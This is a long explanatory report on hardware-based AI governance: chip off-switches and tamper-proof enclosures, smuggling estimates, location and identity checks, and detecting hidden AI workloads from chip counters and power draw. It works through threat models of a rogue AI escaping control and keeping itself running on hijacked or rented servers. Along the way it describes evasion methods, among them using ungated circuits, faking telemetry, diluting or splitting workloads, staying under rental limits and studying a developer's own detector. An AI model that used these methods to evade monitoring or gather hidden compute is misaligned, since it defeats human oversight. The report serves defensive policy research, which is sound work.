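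One variant avoids cryptography. The block and the regulator share a secret of 10,000 random bits, and each monthly licence must reveal 50 bits that the block selects. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret. To answer a new request, it would have to guess about 25 bits, which means up to 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) attempts, or roughly a year at one per second. That is weak by modern cryptographic standards, but a breakthrough in code-breaking wouldn't make it any weaker. Unlike the main design, which keeps no secrets on the chip, the variant could also be vulnerable to someone who reads the chip's memory. Petrie would give every block a different secret so that someone who read one couldn't use it to unlock other blocks.

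Ungated paths are a more serious problem when the attacker is a rogue AI. If a chip can do useful work through circuits that no block controls, an attacker can rewrite a program to use only those circuits. This requires no physical access to the chip, and the same program would work on every chip of that model. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every route through the chip. To defend against an AI without helpers, this audit and the search for shared logical flaws should take priority over resistance to laboratory tools.

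*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a highly capable government would do better to insert a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging than to alter thousands of chips individually, which makes no economic sense. One change could then affect an entire production run. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of them with the approved design. If 1 per cent of chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, although the examiners would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling can't reveal a backdoor already in the approved design.

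### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

The main alternative puts the protection around the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme, usually called flexHEG, that puts an AI chip and a second, simpler "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt what leaves, and enforce rules, for example by refusing to run the chip without a current licence.

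Petrie and Aarne describe several ways for the enclosure to detect tampering. One is a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if somebody breaks it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or unusual voltages and temperatures, and a battery could keep them working when the power is off.

When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that the chip uses to sign claims about itself. The chip can then no longer prove that it is genuine. But someone who only wants to run computations on the chip may not need the key, so the designers also offer an option to disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. An off-switch that has to work against an openly hostile adversary needs this option. A simpler enclosure that only preserves evidence of tampering wouldn't stop the chip, but it may be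 enough for a treaty inspector, who can report a violation months later.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise a rogue AI could destroy the chips people were using against it. An AI that controlled a building's cooling might still be able to set off the temperature sensors, so a temporary halt would be a safer response to heat alone.

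A single enclosure can have thicker defences than thousands of tiny circuits can each have, but anyone who gets through it can reach everything inside. The two designs can be used together, and Petrie lists enclosures among the ways to protect his security blocks.

Heat and repairs make the enclosure difficult to build. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving a gap that tools could fit through. Petrie and Aarne also cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Technicians can't keep opening enclosures that are designed to detect any opening as an attack. A larger enclosure with spare chips inside would need fewer repairs, but each successful break-in would expose more chips.

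In 2025 Petrie and Aarne divided the remaining work into four projects, followed by integration. They thought an outside group could build a working version for $10 million to $100 million.

| Part | Work remaining in 2025 | Estimated effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing seals and sensors to AI servers, then have outsiders attack the result | 2–10 person-years |
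| Guarantee processor | Assess existing network controllers and design an open-source processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Record of computations | Create a way to describe what many chips computed together, and check the description | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic rule checks | Decide from that record whether a workload obeyed the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

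A simple off-switch could omit the last two parts, because the guarantee processor can check a licence without interpreting the workload. But the off-switch would need an enclosure that disables the chip. The roadmap gives this kind of enclosure a lower priority than preserving evidence, and suggests a separate project if a promising defence against openly hostile states emerges.

### Prototypes and successful attacks

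Little of this existed as working hardware by 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published that April, classes both embedded off-switches and flexHEG as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype, but it only measures a chip's power use. In a recruitment post, Jonathan H says the start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, but he gives no test results.

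One possible response to tampering is to destroy the chip with explosives. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports eight tests of small charges on an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three had no effect or an unclear one. The talk's abstract calls the method suitable for immediate deployment, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The experimenters also hadn't connected the charge to a tamper sensor, and they needed permits and licensed staff to run the tests.

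In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. According to SecurityWeek, they extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors and could use the keys to defeat the confidential-computing protection on Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) replied that its protections are still not meant to stop such physical attacks.

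A rogue AI couldn't attach the equipment itself, but if somebody extracted a key and the AI obtained a copy, it might be able to sign false attestations from anywhere. Regulators who rely on attestation to limit spare licences or check firmware would need a separate key for each machine and a quick way to cancel any that leaked.

Purpose-built enclosures have a better record, though experts disagree about how much better. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report that anyone had broken them. Researchers did break an older IBM model. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that the security community had broken every hardware security module it got hold of. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because manufacturers publish little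 about their defences. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that protecting the AI chip is especially hard because stronger security could delay or change the whole product. Separate verification hardware avoids that problem, but it needs protection too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes monitoring a cluster's network traffic with off-the-shelf equipment, identifies physical security and adversarial testing as the main technical challenges at full scale.

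### Chips already sold

Neither design can put new circuits into a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add a hardware change to all the leading designs. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, before the older chips are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after chipmakers start work, so if they started in January 2027, it would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

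Adding hardware to existing servers could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster, and think deployment could take two to four years if integration is easy. But an add-on is easier to separate from the chip than a circuit inside it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none.

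The fleet's growth gives a rough idea of how long those older chips would matter. Installed Nvidia computing power has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, according to the Epoch AI figures. If every new chip from some date has an off-switch, no older chip is retired, and total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the older chips' share after *t* years is 1 / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

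| Years after the changeover | Older chips' share if computing power grows 2.3 times a year | Share if it grows 1.5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 30% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% |

The older chips fall below a tenth of total computing power after 2.8 years at the faster rate and 5.7 years at the slower one. Retirements would shorten both periods. The older chips would make up a larger share of the number of chips than of computing power, because newer chips are more powerful.

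The falling percentages are more reassuring about the race to build the largest models than about a rogue AI looking for somewhere to run. If the changeover is three years away and computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, the world will by then have about 12 times as much unprotected computing power as it had at the start. Three years later that hardware will be only 8 per cent of the total, but all of it will still exist except what has been retired. Each further year of delay would multiply the unprotected stock by 2.3, and an AI that can run on a few hundred chips needs only a tiny part of it.

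## Computers outside any monitoring

Unmonitored compute is AI-capable hardware whose location, owner or use no authority knows. If a chip has no off-switch, the authorities can still have staff unplug it, but only if they know it exists and whom to call. A smuggled server may not appear on any official list. A rented server has a known owner, but the owner may not know what the customer is using it for.

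### Who owns the world's AI chips

The main public counts come from Epoch AI, which compiles them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of 8-bit operations per second. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of these were operating, assuming that chips take three months to go into service.

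Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else owned the remaining 24 per cent or so, about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Large, well-known firms such as xAI and CoreWeave hold a good part of this, so small cloud providers must own much less.

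This concentration helps the defender, since orders to five companies would reach most of the world's AI chips. But a list of owners doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track location, and Epoch's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the chips. Owners also rent their chips out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent.

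Any list would also go out of date quickly. The computing power that manufacturers sell per quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Kind of hardware | Public estimate | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips smuggled to China | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | How much smuggling nobody detects, and how much the Chinese authorities know |
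| Small cloud providers | An unknown part of 4.8 million H100-equivalents | How much of that belongs to large firms |
| Older data-centre chips | A small share of total speed, but a larger share of memory | How many still work, and who has them |
| Consumer graphics cards | Outside Epoch's count, which covers only dedicated AI chips | How many have enough memory and fast links to one another |
| Hijacked machines | None | Which machines an AI could break into at a given time |

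Counting in H100-equivalents understates what older chips can do for a rogue AI. Epoch counts 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, as only 126 H100-equivalents because they are slower. But many A100s have as much memory as an H100, so they can hold models of the same size. An AI that only wanted to keep running could accept the lower speed.

### Chips that went missing

American export controls on AI chips are the best test of whether governments can keep track of hardware. They have been in force since October 2022, and smugglers have a strong reason to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China despite the controls by the end of 2025.

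Epoch used two methods to estimate the number of smuggled chips. The first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch's central assumption was that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each sold, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the figure of 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

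Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) describes some of its evidence as patchy and probably unreliable. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

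Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with smuggling, although the gap doesn't prove that the whole difference was AI chips.

In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. One of them, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China.

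The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider under criminal investigation, is weaker. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. Epoch treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

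A rogue AI couldn't easily take over smuggled chips, because their buyers often paid well above the manufacturer's price and presumably keep them busy. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities may be able to find many of them if they want to. The smuggling figures are more useful as evidence of how much a tracking system can miss. Even companies with warehouses, invoices and shipping agents moved tens of thousands of chips past such a system, and a rogue AI might need only eight.

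### How much hardware is enough

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 1.05 terabytes (TB) when each parameter is stored at 8 bits, or one byte. Storing them at 4 bits halves this to about 0.53 TB, usually with some loss of accuracy. A common AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 0.64 TB altogether.

| | 8 bits per parameter | 4 bits per parameter |
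| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory for the weights | 1.05 TB | 0.53 TB |
| Servers needed | 2 | 1 |
| Memory left over | 0.23 TB | 0.11 TB |

The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is handling and the number of tasks under way, so the 4-bit version could run on one server but couldn't do very much at once. An AI with more ambitious plans would need many servers. A hundred copies at 4 bits would take 800 chips, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 100,000 that O'Gara and colleagues describe as typical for training one frontier model.

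If the low end of Epoch's smuggling estimate is right and the smuggled chips were all H100s, they would fill about 36,000 such servers. A monitoring system designed to find every copy of a rogue AI would have to detect even a lone server, which a system designed to find secret training projects can ignore.

Chips are also improving faster at running agents than in raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

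### Scattered machines and slow links

Consumer graphics cards have less memory, so it would take 22 cards with 24 gigabytes each to hold the 4-bit weights, not counting working memory. This can work reasonably well if all 22 are in one room on a fast local network, but if they are in 22 different homes, the connections between them become the main limit.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't start the next until it has finished the last. When several machines share a model, each usually holds some of its layers, and the data for each token has to pass through every machine in order. Suppose each hop over the internet takes 50 milliseconds. Going round 22 homes would then take 1.1 seconds per token, even if the cards did their calculations instantly. A plan that needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three hours, compared with 200 seconds on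 a single server producing 50 tokens a second.

The machines can fill the waiting time by working on many texts at once, but the capacity of the links then limits them. If each token requires sending 32 kilobytes of intermediate results at every hop, a home connection that uploads 2.5 megabytes a second could pass on about 78 tokens a second, shared among all the texts. A data-centre link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle about 31,000. An AI spread over home computers might therefore manage many slow, separate jobs, but it would struggle to outthink responders when time is short.

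Home computers also get switched off. If each of 22 machines were available 95 per cent of the time, all 22 would be available at once only 32 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>22</sup>). The AI could keep spare copies of each layer, but this would require more machines and more communication.

Experimental results are roughly in line with these numbers. In 2022, Petals, software that splits a model among volunteers' computers, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. Better software and smaller models could raise that speed. A model small enough to fit on one card doesn't need to be split, though it will usually be less capable.

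Training normally needs even more communication, because the machines must keep combining what each has learned. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, has them work separately for longer between exchanges. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. In 2024, Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s across three continents, with the chips busy 83 to 96 per cent of the time. That model was about a hundred times smaller than the one in the memory example, and the chips were in data-centre servers. The result makes it plausible that a rogue AI could retrain small models on scattered servers, but it is weak evidence that one could train a frontier model on hijacked home computers.

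### Tracking shipments and registering chips

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries should soon begin tracking AI hardware, covering both past and new shipments, because tracking gets harder the longer they wait. Manufacturers know their first customers, but their records go out of date when a customer passes the chips on. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS investigation's finding that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia.

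A registry could track chips through these later sales if each new owner had to report them and the old owner remained responsible until then. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A registry that recorded only imports would still not show which chips had later left a data centre.

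In November 2026 the United States formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system but was never enforced. The replacement requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers.

### Checking where chips are

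The Chip Security Act would let companies verify a chip's location by inspecting sites, making sworn statements, or having the chip report where it is when it connects. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, describes the last method as the hardest to evade. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found it the cheapest.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 500 kilometres away. Somebody could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but they couldn't make it seem closer unless they extracted its signing key and used another machine near the server to answer for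 it.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness grade. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which appeared that December, shows that software can already report the location of chips whose owners cooperate, but it provides much less evidence about tracking chips whose owners don't.

Designers intended location checks to catch smuggled chips, which are in the wrong place. Even a perfect check would not detect a rogue AI on a rented or hijacked server, because the AI's chip is where it should be. Location data would help responders get to that chip only after they had identified it by other means.

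Inspections have a similar limit, since a visit can confirm that a customer still has 5,000 chips without revealing what those chips are running. Inspectors can also be fooled, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed. They can make this much harder by having each chip sign a random number on the spot, since a dummy has no genuine key. Nvidia now plans to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

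| Tool | Readiness in 2025, according to Barnett and colleagues | Legal position in early December 2026 | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipment tracking | High | American export licences for some countries | Later sales and leases |
| Registered data centres | Medium | Malaysia has announced disclosure rules | Sites that don't register |
| Location checks built into chips | Low | Chip Security Act not yet passed, and it allows other methods | Misuse of a chip in its proper place |
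| Inspections | High | The Commerce Department inspects some exported servers | Small sites and changes between visits |
| Consumer hardware controls | Low | Outside the American measures described here | Nearly everything, at present |

In 2027, Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law than the Chip Security Act. Infobae reports that it would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

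### Checking who rents them

Cloud providers could ask customers who they are, as banks do. American policy has begun to move in this direction, although its target is China. Under a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign.

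The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies across data centres linked to work as one, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing its work among them. But a customer can stay under the limit and still use 93 eight-chip servers, enough for 93 copies of the model in the memory example. The rule doesn't cover customers with no parent company in the listed countries, however many chips they use.

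The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, also covers remote access by Chinese firms, Eastland reports.

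### Can controls on buying and renting stop a rogue AI?

Some researchers see payment as the easiest place to stop a rogue AI. They argue that it may be hard to prevent an AI from stealing money, but that spending the money on computing power leaves a trail. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, one eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year, and a hundred cost about $14 million. The AI would need a steady income, accounts that passed scrutiny, and suppliers who didn't question its purchases. The agents in METR's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests did badly at earning money and passing identity checks.

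Others think small server rentals are too common to police. Customers can often rent a server with few checks, and a rogue AI could also act through a company or a human accomplice. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep its rules loose to attract business, and an AI would need only a few willing suppliers.

Small customers are hard to screen, even with a good test, because there are so many of them. Suppose a million customers rent one server each and ten are fronts for a rogue AI. A check that catches nine in ten fronts and wrongly flags one in a hundred ordinary customers would find nine fronts but also flag about 10,000 ordinary customers. If 500 customers rent more than a thousand chips each, the same check would wrongly flag about five of them, and investigators could look into every one.

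The case for blocking payment is strong for large purchases but rather weak for single servers. I.D. checks on small customers would still be useful, because once responders had found one copy of the AI, the records could lead them to others that shared a name, a payment method or a supplier. Providers would have to keep those records beforehand and share them quickly.

Neither side's argument covers an AI that doesn't pay for its computing power. If it hijacks a server, the owner has already passed the identity check and pays the bill. Registries and location checks would show nothing unusual, and the only sign might be a change in the chips' workload.

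## Disguised AI workloads in data centres

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is running, usually from outside measurements and without reading the program or its data.

A cloud provider controls the hardware and the software underneath its customers' programs, so it can take measurements that an AI posing as a customer can't alter, unless the AI breaks out of its rented machine. But the provider often doesn't know what a customer is trying to do, and customers expect it not to look at their data.

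An AI developer running its own cluster can read every program, input and output. But rogue jobs are hard to spot because thousands of similar jobs run side by side, and AI agents legitimately start many of them. The small rogue deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 would use about as much computing power as one employee does, so they could pass for another experiment. An agent with an employee's permissions might also be able to access the monitoring software.

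Most published experiments test whether a chip is training a model. Detecting training would help catch an AI that was retraining itself or building a successor. But an AI needs only inference to keep acting, and many rented chips are supposed to be running inference.

| Signal | Does it separate training from inference? | Does it separate AI from other heavy computing? | Cost in privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
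| Customer identity and billing | Roughly, from the size and length of the rental | Roughly, from the kind of chip | Low, because providers already hold the records |
| Processor and memory counters | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests | Low, because they contain no code, data or weights |
| Power draw | Yes, in tests | Yes close to the chip, less reliably for a whole site | Low for a whole site, higher close to the chip |
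| Traffic between chips | Often, for large jobs | Partly | Low for volume and timing, high for content |
| Attested code | Yes, if somebody has examined the program | Yes, on the same condition | High, unless the chip reports only a summary |

### Billing records and chip counters

Cloud providers can roughly sort jobs using data they already collect for billing, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). A customer who rents 10,000 linked chips for three months is probably training a large model, but the purpose of an eight-chip rental is hard to infer. The paper also cites a 2022 classifier that was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, but warns that this result may not carry over to the largest jobs in a working data centre.

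*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that customers could deliberately make their usage irregular, or split a job among several accounts or providers. Splitting slows down the training of a large model, because the parts have to exchange data over slower links. It is much less of a problem for an AI that only wants to run many separate copies of itself, since each copy can work alone.

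Chip counters give more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data passing to and from the server. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

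One detector identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other workloads as training. It relied heavily on how the measurements changed over time, because measurements from a single moment can mislead. In a separate test, 101 of 286 inference set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool the detector over five rounds, retraining it after each one. Their 20 families of disguise included imitating other kinds of computing, diluting training with large amounts of inference, and splitting work among chips. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise. After training on other disguises, it caught on average 95 per cent of the runs that used a disguise new to it. When the evader had been able to study an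 earlier version of the detector, the detector caught between 43 and 87 per cent of runs.

A tenant in a rented cloud would normally have no access to the detector. Inside a developer's own cluster, an AI might read the detector's code or might have helped write it, so the developer should plan for the lower figures. The developer could also keep the detector on separate machines that its AI agents can't reach.

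An AI that controls the software that reads the counters could easily fake the readings, either by inventing values or by replaying a recording of an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can do this, and say that a real system would need protected counters and signed readings. They also found a cheap cross-check, a smart plug that recorded the power drawn by the whole of one test computer. Some disguises made the main processor work so hard that power use outside the GPU rose from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200, which the GPU's counters did not register.

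None of these tests shows that counters can distinguish a rogue AI's inference from that of a customer's chatbot. The closest result Rahman and Tajdari discuss comes from WAVE, a system that tells kinds of inference apart with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. But WAVE depends on a debugging tool that makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, which rules out continuous use. Even a faster version would not reveal who had asked a chip to run a model or why.

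### Hidden cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by performing enormous numbers of calculations. Some do this secretly on other people's cloud accounts, leaving the account owners to pay for the computing. Like a rogue AI on a hijacked server, they want to use computing time without the owner noticing.

Researchers have already used processor counters to look for covert mining. In a 2019 study described by Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners might escape detection by limiting their activity, but would make less profit. An AI that slowed itself down to avoid attention would face a similar trade-off, but if its only goal were to survive, it could keep running at speeds too slow for a miner to make any profit.

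Known cases of hidden cryptocurrency mining give only a minimum rate for hidden jobs, because miners who escape detection aren't counted. These cases also suggest that investigators looking for a rogue AI would usually find miners instead. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, of which 500 contain hidden miners and one contains a rogue AI. A detector with a 90 per cent chance of catching each would find about 450 miners and probably the AI. As with identity checks on small customers, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would add about 10,000 innocent accounts to the list.

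An analyst who assumed that every alarm was either innocent or caused by cryptocurrency mining would almost always be right. The obvious response to mining is to suspend the account and delete the machine. If the machine was actually running a rogue AI, this would stop that copy but destroy evidence that could lead to others, such as stolen credentials and the addresses the AI had contacted. Providers could preserve this evidence by saving the machine's memory and disk before deleting it. They could also prioritise accounts that suddenly start running AI, since the counters distinguish AI from mining fairly well.

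### Power draw

Training has a physical signature that is hard to remove. Inference only passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. An AI can spread the extra work over a longer period, but it can't avoid that work if it trains this way.

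Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including leaving the chip idle. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. The inference runs processed existing text without generating any, so they don't represent a normal chatbot very well.

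They then made another 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise. A detector trained on three of these caught the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, except when the fourth was a form of dilution in which the chip made small changes to a model between long stretches of inference. The detector caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent when the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power as the weights changed.

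In tests on four of the models, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a job that would normally take ten days would take between 14 and 33. This would be a serious handicap for an AI trying to keep up with the leading companies, but perhaps not for one that was prepared to wait.

A probe of this kind doesn't depend on the chip's software, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Covering every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would take 100,000 probes. Probes can also expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals like these.

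One electricity meter for the whole site would be cheaper and reveal less. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second. Their power use falls by around 30 per cent during each exchange, which gives the site's electricity demand a regular rhythm. Ordinary inference lacks this rhythm because the server keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones.

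In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a site meter could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency changes. The method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for a strong fluctuation that continues from piece to piece without sudden jumps in frequency.

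In simulations, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from a single five-minute recording, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day contains 288 such recordings, so an honest site would cause about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many recordings, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent for a whole day.

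Of the eight disguises they tried, only one hid training from this method in more than a quarter of the recordings. It made the training cycle extremely irregular.

| Version of the irregular disguise | Five-minute recordings in which it hid training | Runs detected within a day | Computing power needed to reach the same result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 55% | 100% | 3.7 times as much |
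| Second | 73% | 87% | 1.9 times as much |

The last column comes from real training of a very small language model, so its figures might not hold for a frontier model. The rest of the evidence is simulated, and the researchers had no measurements to check the inference part of the simulation against. Bulk inference or other repetitive computing could also produce a rhythm like that of training. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand to protect the grid would hide the rhythm, but inspectors could place a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

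A site meter is much less useful inside an AI developer's cluster, where approved training produces its own rhythms and it would be difficult to tell which rhythm belongs to which job. The hidden job also has to be large for the meter to detect it. In the dilution tests, training made up at least a fifth of the site's AI load, whereas eight chips in a cluster of 100,000 would make up less than 0.01 per cent.

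### How much work a power meter can miss

An inspector could check whether a site's energy use matches the work its operator has declared, instead of trying to identify what kind of job is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could escape such a check. They measured the energy use of Nvidia A100 chips and assumed a perfect meter.

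Time is the first of two limits on the hidden work. If declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, hidden work has to fit into the remaining 1 − *h*. An A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work is 8-bit, the limit is 2(1 − *h*).

The second limit is energy. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in tests, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure. An operator who keeps the declared work near the lower one can use the difference for hidden operations, which need as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The difference on each declared operation could therefore power about (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14 hidden ones. Uncertainty about the power an idle chip uses leaves room for more hidden work, equal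 to about 0.26 of the chip's capacity.

The most hidden work that the meter can't rule out is the smaller of the two limits:

min[2.14*h* + 0.26, 2(1 − *h*)].

This is largest when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. Both limits are then about 1.16, so the chip could have spent all its remaining time on hidden work and still used a plausible amount of energy.

That figure is an upper bound, since one job may not be able to combine all the most favourable conditions. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues built to fool the meter could hide at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. They reduced the upper bound to 0.059 by adding other restrictions, including re-running the declared work under conditions the inspector can observe.

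Nobody has tested whether the lowest bound, 5.9% of capacity, holds for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Even if it did, an inspector couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the capacity of 5,900 chips, or about 737 servers with eight chips each. One such server can hold a compressed model with a trillion parameters. Energy accounting might therefore detect a large secret training run but miss hundreds of copies of a rogue AI.

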